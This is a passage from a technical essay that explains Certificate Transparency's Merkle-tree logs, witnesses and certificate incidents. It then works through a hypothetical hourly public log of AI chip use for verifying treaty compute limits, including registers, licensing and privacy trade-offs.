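If a log used a hash chain, proving that it contains an old entry would require sending much of the chain. Crosby and Wallach estimated that this proof might take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their system needed 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree.

This example uses a log with eight certificates. In the table, H(1, a, b) means the SHA-256 hash of 1, a and b joined end to end.

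| Level | Hashes | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h | a = H(0, certificate 1), b = H(0, certificate 2), and so on |
| Pairs | ab, cd, ef, gh | ab = H(1, a, b), cd = H(1, c, d), and so on |
| Fours | abcd, efgh | abcd = H(1, ab, cd), efgh = H(1, ef, gh) |
| Root | One hash | root = H(1, abcd, efgh) |

The 0 and the 1 distinguish leaf hashes from higher hashes. Without them, somebody could present the hashes a and b, joined together, as a certificate, and its hash would match ab. The root depends on all eight certificates, so it can serve as the log head. The operator signs it together with the time and the number of entries.

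An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. Suppose a website owner has certificate 6 and the signed root. The log sends three hashes, e, gh and abcd, and the owner calculates:

1. f = H(0, certificate 6)
2. ef = H(1, e, f)
3. efgh = H(1, ef, gh)
4. root = H(1, abcd, efgh)

If the last value equals the signed root, certificate 6 is the sixth entry. The owner can check this without seeing the other seven certificates. To fake the proof, the log operator would have to find different inputs that give the same hash, which is infeasible.

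A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the head, abcd, when the log held four certificates. The log now holds eight and sends the auditor a single hash, efgh. The auditor calculates H(1, abcd, efgh) and compares it with the new root. If they match, the old four-entry tree is the left half of the new one, with nothing changed, removed or reordered. If the operator had altered certificate 2, the hash of the left half would no longer be abcd, and the operator could not find a value of efgh that made the auditor's result match the new root.

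The proof is longer if the old tree is not a complete half of the new one. An auditor who saved the head when the log had three entries, H(1, ab, c), needs four hashes: c, d, ab and efgh. The auditor uses ab and c to rebuild the old head, then uses all four to calculate the new root.

Each 32-byte hash in an inclusion proof moves the calculation up one level, and a tree with n entries has about log₂ n levels.

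| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |
| 127 billion | 37 | 1,184 bytes |

A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. The last row roughly matches the size of the whole system today. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* counts 127.4 billion entries and 30.1 billion different certificates across all current and retired logs.

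People had long used Merkle trees to protect fixed collections of data. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach introduced the history tree, a growing Merkle tree whose earlier versions can be rebuilt to prove that two versions agree on past entries. Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially the same, except in how it handles incomplete levels.

Crosby and Wallach also warned that the tree does not prevent undetected changes by itself. A log operator who knows that nobody will check a particular head can change whatever it covers without being caught. They therefore require frequent audits and at least one honest auditor. Whoever submits an entry should also pass the resulting head to auditors immediately.

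### Two versions of one log

A log operator who helps a forger can keep two trees. Suppose entry 6 is a false certificate for a bank in the tree the victim sees and a harmless certificate for a flower shop in the tree the bank sees. The other seven entries are the same.

| Check | Victim | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the head | Passes | Passes |
| Inclusion proof for entry 6 | Passes, for the false certificate | Passes, for the flower shop's certificate |
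| Consistency with the old four-entry head | Passes | Passes |
| Comparing the victim's head with the bank's | Fails: one log, eight entries, two roots | Fails, for the same reason |

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the tree under a particular head, but not that other people have the same head. Both versions extend the same first four entries, so consistency proofs do not expose the split until someone compares a head from one version with a head from the other. If the two heads cover different numbers of entries, the readers can ask the log's operator to prove that the larger tree extends the smaller. The operator cannot do so, because the trees differ at entry 6.

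Two conflicting heads with valid signatures prove to anyone that either the log's operator signed both or someone stole its signing key. Browsers would have to drop the log in either case.

Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who used the logs to gossip, meaning to compare heads with one another, and left the details to a later document. Ordinary browsers still do not do this. A few large organisations do most of the checking. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that Chrome's security team runs to test whether logs are available, include the certificates they accepted and keep their trees consistent. Some of these checks run almost in real time.

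A log could give one victim false information and still show Chrome's program the correct tree. Chrome therefore also uses SCT auditing, which checks promises from certificates that people have encountered. If a log signed a promise for a false certificate and the certificate is missing from the public tree, the check fails. Hardenize, a security company, links SCT auditing to Chrome's decision in 2022 to stop requiring a promise from one of Google's own logs for every certificate. That rule had given Google a complete view of those certificates but made its logs a single point of failure.

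Independent witnesses offer a stronger defence against split views. A witness stores the latest head it has signed for each log. When the log grows, the witness asks for a consistency proof and co-signs the new head only if the proof is correct. A reader accepts a head only if enough witnesses have signed it. Witnesses do not have to read the entries. Readers do not have to contact one another, so the method works even if an attacker controls a reader's internet connection.

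The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses an operator would have to corrupt to get two conflicting versions of the log signed. If there are n witnesses and each head needs k signatures, the two groups of signers share at least 2k − n members. An honest witness would sign only one version, so any witness who signed both must be dishonest. With five witnesses, one corrupt witness could be enough if three signatures are required, but the operator would need at least three if four are required.

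Witnesses have played little part in protecting web certificates so far. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) mentions witnessing only briefly, as a mechanism that links different kinds of transparency log. Browsers require promises from logs, not signatures from witnesses. Requiring several promises still makes cheating harder. Chrome and Safari require two for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one, so an attacker needs the help of two or three logs as well as a false certificate.

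### False certificates found in the logs

The first major discovery came in September 2015, when Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The issuer was Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, which turned out to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Chrome had begun requiring logging that year, but only for Extended Validation certificates, for which authorities check the applicant's identity more thoroughly. The google.com certificate was of this type, and an ordinary one might never have been logged.

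Browsers then widened the requirement in stages.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Chrome requires logging for new Extended Validation certificates |
| June 2016 | Chrome requires it for all new Symantec certificates |
| April 2018 | Chrome requires it for all new certificates |
| February 2025 | Firefox requires it on desktop computers |
| November 2025 | Firefox requires it on Android |

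Safari also requires logging. Firefox was the last of the three browsers to require it, so for almost seven years a forger could still have used an unlogged certificate against Firefox users.

In September 2026, attackers took over the systems that run the national domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). They changed the records that direct traffic to websites under those domains, which let them pass the certificate authorities' checks and obtain certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (Google, 2026) states that the company had no reason to think the authorities had done anything wrong. Google blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome and had the authorities revoke them. It then searched the logs, identified other organisations that the attackers had apparently targeted,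 and blocked those certificates too.

According to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*, the technology site iTnews compared the same logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates and counted 32 unauthorized certificates issued between 22 and 27 September. In each country, most were issued within about 90 minutes. Nobody has reproduced the count, but the data are public. The logs would have shown the first certificates within a day, yet Google learned of the attacks only in the week before its announcement on 6 October. The earliest false certificates may therefore have worked for most of a week.

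Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (2026) reports that Google could not guarantee it had found every affected domain. The logs list every certificate the authorities issued for these domains but do not mark which ones the attackers requested.

### Failed logs and cheaper ones

Chrome requires a log to be available 99 percent of the time and to be entirely correct. If an operator breaks the rules, Chrome can reject the log and stop accepting the log's promises. Log operators do not need a formal audit, because outsiders can test a log's behaviour.

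Several important logs have missed the deadline for adding certificates. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, blames the original design, in which a log immediately signs a promise to add a certificate but adds it later. Aas runs Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. One of its test logs failed when the database reached a limit of 16 terabytes. Readers downloading whole logs also overloaded them, so operators limited download speeds, which delayed the discovery of false certificates.

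By 2025 Let's Encrypt's logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run. Each log stored 7 to 10 terabytes for every six months of certificates, in a database that had to calculate a different answer for every request. Log operators had not adopted a revised standard from 2021. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed a simpler format in 2023, now called the static format, and wrote software for it called Sunlight.

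A static log is a collection of ordinary files, each containing 256 certificates or 256 hashes from one level of the tree. Readers download the files they need and build the proofs themselves. Since 256 is 2⁸, a file of hashes spans eight levels, and a proof for one entry among a billion needs about four such files. The reader downloads roughly 32 kilobytes instead of 960 bytes, but a full file never changes, so any web server can store and deliver it cheaply.

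The new logs also add certificates to the tree, in batches, before they return the signed promises, so an operator can no longer miss the deadline because of a backlog. Each promise includes the certificate's position in the log. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* limits the delay for such logs to one minute.

Public monitoring helped test the new software. When Valsorda launched Sunlight in March 2024, Andrew Ayer connected the monitoring service SSLMate to its 15 public logs. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (2024) reports that the monitor had already found a fault. Let's Encrypt then tested its own Sunlight logs for a year, with a single server handling all writes to each log. Valsorda estimated that running his own log would cost about $10,000 a year, though McPherrin expects Let's Encrypt's production logs to cost more.

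MerkleMap, a monitoring service, rejects the change. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* calculates that storing 20 terabytes on Amazon's database service costs only $27,600 a year, and that the bill should not exceed $200,000 even with powerful machines and several copies. The company also thinks the old format would cost less than $20,000 on dedicated hardware. Aas attributes much of the expense to serving readers but did not publish a breakdown, so the dispute is hard to settle. Some of the saving may come from leaving expensive cloud databases rather than from the new format. Anyone who relies on a monitor that ignores static logs will now miss part of the record.

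Chrome prepared for this by requiring every certificate to carry at least one promise from an old-format log. In *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025), a Chrome engineer explains that the rule protected websites if the new software failed in several logs at once, and also accommodated monitors that could not yet read the new format. In November 2025 he opened a discussion about dropping the rule. The following month, Let's Encrypt made its old logs, called Oak, read-only, and it now runs only static logs.

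Log retirement is usually routine. Operators divide their logs by certificate expiry date and close each part after all its certificates have expired. ctlogs.dev lists 84 active logs and 115 that are archived or read-only. A retired log may eventually go offline, but copies can survive elsewhere, and ctlogs.dev has certificates going back to 2013.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) proposes another design, in which certificates combine the authority's statement with public logging. The main reason is size. A certificate now carries the authority's signature plus one for each log's promise, and signatures that resist quantum computers are much larger than today's.

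### Why authorities and owners take part

Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers would otherwise reject them. A customer whose website displayed a security warning would soon complain or change supplier. This pressure got almost all public certificates into the logs without regulators having to inspect the authorities or the authorities having to be honest.

An authority could still issue an unlogged certificate to a customer who did not need browsers to accept it. Chrome's rules for authorities have since closed this gap by requiring them to log all precertificates and final certificates by 15 June 2026. DigiCert, which had let customers opt out of logging, ended that option on 1 June.

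The case of eMudhra, an Indian authority, shows how much depends on the browser's refusal. In October 2026 a researcher reported that eight of its signing keys were guessable. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop in under a second. Each key should have been a random 384-bit number, but each was a number below 256, and one was 4. Since April 2025, anyone who looked at the public certificates could have worked out the keys and signed false certificates.

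Chrome's team could nevertheless tell that Chrome would not have accepted a forged website certificate by default, because no website certificate from the affected authorities had ever appeared in the logs. Six of the eight keys were for website certificates, and the other two were for signing software, which the browsers' rule does not cover.

Most other software offers no such assurance. Helme notes that tools such as curl, Python and Java trust a stored list of authorities, and by default do not check the logs or whether a certificate has been revoked. An attacker could have used a forged certificate against an automatic software update without it appearing in the logs. The empty record is therefore good evidence about Chrome's users but little evidence about everyone else.

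Somebody still has to recognise a false certificate after it is logged. This is easy for the domain's owner, who knows which certificates they requested and can find any others by searching the log for the domain's name. The owner also has the most reason to look, an advantage that records of chip use would lack.

The search is easy to automate. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring* describes a service that emails domain owners whenever an authority issues a certificate for their domain, except those Cloudflare requested itself. The service is off by default, and most alerts are routine. An owner who finds a false certificate must ask the issuing authority to revoke it or browser makers to block it. After the September hijacks, Google urged owners to watch the logs for all their domains, including those they seldom use.

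## A public log of AI chip use

A log of AI chip use would need somebody to reject usage records that aren't in the log, as browsers do with website certificates, and somebody to spot false records, as domain owners do with certificates for their sites. In some AI services, a user's phone already refuses to send data to a server unless a log lists that server's software.

### Logs of AI server software

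Apple answers the more demanding AI requests from its phones and computers on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. A server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so users need some assurance about what its software does with their data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system in 2024, describes the check:

1. Apple adds a hash of every software release to an append-only log.
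2. Each server attests to the software it is running.
3. The user's device compares the attested hashes with the releases in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request only to the public keys of servers that match, so a server running unlogged software cannot read it.

Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, so a release may run for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download the releases and check the log's consistency.

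In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel TDX processors. The TEE.fail attack extracted keys from TDX machines, but Apple bases the attestation of sensitive components on at least two independent manufacturers, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to forge it. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that the full protections were not yet in place at the announcement and that Apple planned to add them during beta testing.

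Meta built a similar service to summarise WhatsApp messages. Before connecting to a server, the phone compares the server's measurements with a third party's ledger, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025). The internet company Cloudflare keeps that ledger, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on the service. Google's Private AI Compute also has a transparency log. NCC Group's *Public Report* on that system describes a review by ten consultants that included the log's cryptography.

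The security company Trail of Bits found several serious weaknesses in Meta's system. The attestation did not show that a machine belonged to Meta, so a genuine AMD processor somewhere else might have passed. The system also did not enforce the log's namespaces, the labels that separate one kind of entry from another. Outsiders could not reproduce the server images, which made the images hard to review. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* notes that a log stops an operator from secretly deploying a malicious version of the software but does not guarantee that anyone has inspected it.

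These logs list the software that may run on the servers, but not how much work a server did or for whom. One software entry can cover thousands of servers, so a researcher who inspects that release has checked it for all of them. A usage log needs a new entry for every chip in every period, and an outsider who inspects one entry learns nothing about the next.

### An hourly entry from every chip

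The following design is an illustration, not a published proposal. Suppose an agreement covers ten million chips, the number Shavit assumed for the whole world, and three organisations each run a log. Every hour:

1. The chip's firmware writes an activity record with the minutes it was busy, the operations it performed and the number of chips it was linked to.
2. The firmware generates a random number r and computes a commitment, c = H(r || record).
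3. The chip signs the commitment together with its identifier, the hour and a counter, and sends this entry to the three logs. The owner stores the record and r.
4. Each log checks that the chip is on a register and that the signature is valid. It adds the entry to its tree and returns a signed receipt for that exact entry.
5. Witnesses check that each log's new head extends the previous one, and co-sign it.

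Months later, the verifier picks some entries to challenge. The owner hands over the record and r for each one. The verifier recomputes the commitment and uses an inclusion proof to check that the commitment is in the log.

The random number r keeps the record secret until then. A chip can be busy for 0 to 60 minutes in an hour. If it can be linked to 1 to 10,000 chips, there are only 610,000 combinations. Without r, anybody could hash them all in a moment and find the one that matched. All idle chips would also have the same hash.

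WhatsApp already has a witness for its log of users' encryption keys. Cloudflare checks that each version of the log follows the one before, then signs it.

Ten million chips, each adding one entry an hour, would make 87.6 billion entries a year, over two-thirds as many as all the web's certificate logs have collected since 2013. An inclusion proof would take 37 hashes, or 1,184 bytes. If each entry took 128 bytes, each log would need about 11 terabytes a year, plus a few more for the hash tree. One of Let's Encrypt's old logs stored about as much in a year. If the chips reported at staggered times, each log would receive about 2,800 entries a second.

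If the records were true, the verifier could find a large training run by opening a small sample of entries. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations occupies about 193,000 H100s for 30 days, or 1.9 percent of the ten million chips. If the verifier opened 154 random entries from that month, it would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one from the run, and the other 7.2 billion records would stay secret.

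The table compares the main jobs in the two systems.

| Job | Web certificates | Chip use |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting entries | Certificate authority | The chip, over the owner's network |
| Refusing anything unlogged | Browser | Cloud customer, licence server or the chip itself |
| Recognising a false entry | Domain owner | A verifier with other evidence, or sometimes a customer |
| Knowing which entries should exist | Nobody has to | Whoever keeps a register of chips |
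| Looking for split views | Mainly browser makers | Witnesses, ideally from rival states |

### Refusing an unlogged chip

A company that rents chips could ask for recent receipts before sending any data. Apple devices similarly check a server's software, but they do it to protect their own users. A company that rents GPUs gains little from the provider's usage log, and one planning a forbidden run would look for a provider without a log. A law could require customers to ask for receipts, but it would still not cover companies that train on their own chips, because they have no customer at that stage.

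A licence server could reach those companies. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes offline licensing, under which a chip uses up its licence as it computes. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. A licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations would keep an H100 running at full speed for about 30 days. The server could withhold the next licence until the chip's log was complete.

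A longer licence gives a cheat more time before the refusal takes effect, but a shorter one makes honest owners more dependent on the server. Ansari cites a design in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 percent of its normal performance, and notes that Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. He considers the main objection political, because whoever controls the licences can shut down another country's chips.

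The chip itself could also refuse to run unless the logs return receipts, as in Shavit's snapshot scheme. Browsers don't have to contact a log because the certificate contains the logs' promises, but a chip would need a new receipt every hour. Suppose each log is available 99 percent of the time, the minimum Chrome sets for certificate logs. A chip that relied on one log would be stopped for about 88 hours a year. If it needed receipts from any two of three logs, and their outages were independent, it would be stopped for about 2.6 hours a year. Letting the chip run for up to a day without new receipts would prevent most of the remaining stoppages.

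This third option also gives some protection against a stolen signing key, which the other two do not. An owner with the key can send the logs an invented "idle" entry and collect genuine receipts for it, which would satisfy a customer or a licence server. The chip would reject those receipts because they do not match its own entry. To keep the chip running, the owner would have to log the real entry as well, and the verifier would see two entries for the same chip and hour. To hide the chip's use, the owner would therefore have to defeat the firmware's check as well as steal the key.

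Experts disagree about whether to build any of this into chips. Ansari cites one group of researchers who call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and Nvidia opposes kill switches. CNAS is more optimistic and recommends that the US government exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to add them. It also warns against repeating the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip that the National Security Agency promoted as a security improvement even though it had a back door for government officials.

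### Recognising a false entry

Chip use has no equivalent of the domain owner who spots a false certificate. If a chip is recorded as idle during an hour of forbidden training, the person who knows the record is false is usually the owner, who wanted it falsified. Outsiders cannot detect the error either, because they see only a random-looking hash, and even an opened record contains just a few plausible numbers.

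Cloud customers can expose some false logs. If a provider rents out a GPU for 20 hours but logs only 6, the customer's invoice contradicts the log. The chip could also include a value signed by the customer in each record, so that the provider could not hide the rental without the customer's help. A provider and customer working together could still invent a record.

Providers already hold much of the information. Ansari lists chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power use among the records they keep for billing and other commercial purposes, and he rates these records as usable now. By contrast, he cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the chips would come into use only after another 4 years. But billing records do not cover companies that run their own chips, and no provider sees what a customer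 does elsewhere.

A shared log could fill the second gap. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a regulatory limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. Suppose the limit is 139 million H100-hours, enough for 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the warning comes at half of that. A customer who divides a run of that size equally among four providers uses about 35 million hours with each and sets off no warning. If all four providers recorded the hours in one log under the same customer identity, the combined total would be visible.

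The customer could respond by using a different company name with each provider. CNAS estimates that a shell company takes hours or days to set up and costs a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose one. Providers would have to find out who really owned each customer, as banks do.

An hourly log would limit how companies could adjust their accounts later, even if nobody could immediately spot a false entry. Ansari observes that rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have depended on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. The EU applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company that finished just over such a limit could currently lower its estimate. With a log, it would have committed to the hourly figures before it knew the total.

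### A register of chips

Public logs of web certificates don't need a list of every certificate that should exist, because a browser rejects any certificate that isn't logged. A chip that doesn't appear in a log can still train a model unless something stops it, so the verifier needs a register of chip serial numbers and a rule for when each chip must report.

No such register exists for exported chips. CNAS writes that exporters and Commerce Department officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip after export, which is partly why the controls apply so broadly. Ansari rates a register as achievable in the near term. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make the most advanced types of chip, so manufacturers could register new chips before shipping them. Registering those already sold would be much harder because their owners might not come forward.

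The register also has to connect each number to a physical chip. Apple does this for its own servers by photographing the components in high resolution, sealing each server and activating a tamper switch. Staff inspect the servers again on arrival, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process, and each approved server gets its own certificate. For the servers in Google's data centres, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware, although it did not specify in its announcement who can read it. These measures protect a buyer who wants to discover swapped parts, but an owner hiding chips from a regulator would want the swaps to go unnoticed.

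Ansari describes several approaches to registers. One group proposes recording serial numbers on a blockchain. Another researcher suggests identifying chips by tiny physical differences between them, which would need more study. A third proposal uses existing customs data to look for suspicious trade routes. This could start now, but it tracks shipments rather than individual chips. A blockchain would suit a register that changes only when somebody sells or destroys a chip, but it would be expensive for hourly records. At the price Bindschaedler and colleagues paid to publish log heads, recording 87.6 billion entries separately would cost about $200 million a year.

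Once the register exists, a missing entry becomes visible. Ten million chips reporting hourly should produce 240 million entries a day, and if 1 percent are offline, 2.4 million will be missing on a normal day. In a case CNAS cites, a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia and installed them in a data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Under hourly reporting, their disappearance would have added 57,600 missing entries a day. That is too few to stand out in the worldwide total, but it would be easy to find 2,400 chips at one site that stopped reporting at the same time.

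The smuggler could keep the chips reporting by forwarding their entries over the internet, so the register would need a separate location check. Ansari cites an estimate that a check based on signal delay, using several dozen landmark servers, would cost less than $1 million over several years. That is far below the IAPS estimate of at least $2.5 million a year.

### What an hourly log reveals

Hashing the records does not hide how many chips an owner has. Anyone who matched identifiers to companies could count each company's chips, see new ones on the day they started work, and notice when a cluster broke down. Competitors and foreign militaries would value this information.

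Some of the leaks are easy to prevent. If chips reported only while working, the timing of the entries would show when each chip was busy, so idle chips have to report too, with entries of the same size. Encrypted services can leak information in the same way. Trail of Bits noted that Meta's system did not disguise the length of the AI's answers, but rated this a minor problem.

The network path is harder to hide, because a log operator could learn from internet addresses which entries came from the same building. Chips could send their entries through a relay run by another company, which would hide their addresses from the operator. Apple and Meta both do this with users' requests to their servers. Chips could also change identifiers every month, with only the verifier holding the key that links each new identifier to a serial number. Readers would still see the total number of chips, and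 might link old identifiers to new ones if a group of chips always went offline together.

Alternatively, each data centre could combine its chips' entries into a private tree and submit only the root. With 1,000 sites of 10,000 chips each, the public log would receive 8.76 million entries a year instead of 87.6 billion. Proving that one chip's entry was included would take 14 hashes from the site's tree and 24 from the public one, a total of 38 hashes, or 1,216 bytes. The owner could hide the number of real chips by filling every site's tree to 16,384 places with random hashes. However, outsiders could no longer notice a missing chip. The verifier would have to compare the site's list with the register, downloading about 320 kilobytes of hashes per site each hour.

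A log can be partly public. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes a system in which outsiders can audit Meta's programs, its lists of revoked items and the identities of approved servers, while the AI models and Meta's instructions to them stay private. For a chip log, the main choice is who may read the full entries.

| Readers of the full entries | Advantage | Disadvantage |
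|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Any outsider can check the log and count chips | Competitors and foreign militaries can count them too |
| National regulators | Commercial secrets stay with officials | A regulator may protect companies in its own country |
| Treaty parties | Each side has a reason to look for the other's cheating | Each side learns the size of the other's fleet |

Publishing the full log seems hard to justify, because the public could not recognise a false record and owners would have good reasons to object. A better compromise would be to publish only the log heads and let the treaty parties read the entries. Each party would have to reveal its total number of chips to the other, but a verifier could hardly enforce a limit on chips without that number. A party that refused to reveal it, perhaps to protect military computing, would need exemptions, and the other side would need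 another way to check that the exempt chips were not training a forbidden model.

Rival states would also make good witnesses, since neither would want to help the other hide a change to the log. If every head needed both states' signatures, an operator could create a split view only by corrupting both witnesses. But either state could then delay the log by refusing to sign, and if chips stopped without a co-signed head, that state could shut down the other's data centres. It would be safer for the chips to need only receipts from the logs to keep running, and for the treaty to set a deadline by which a state must sign a head or explain its refusal.
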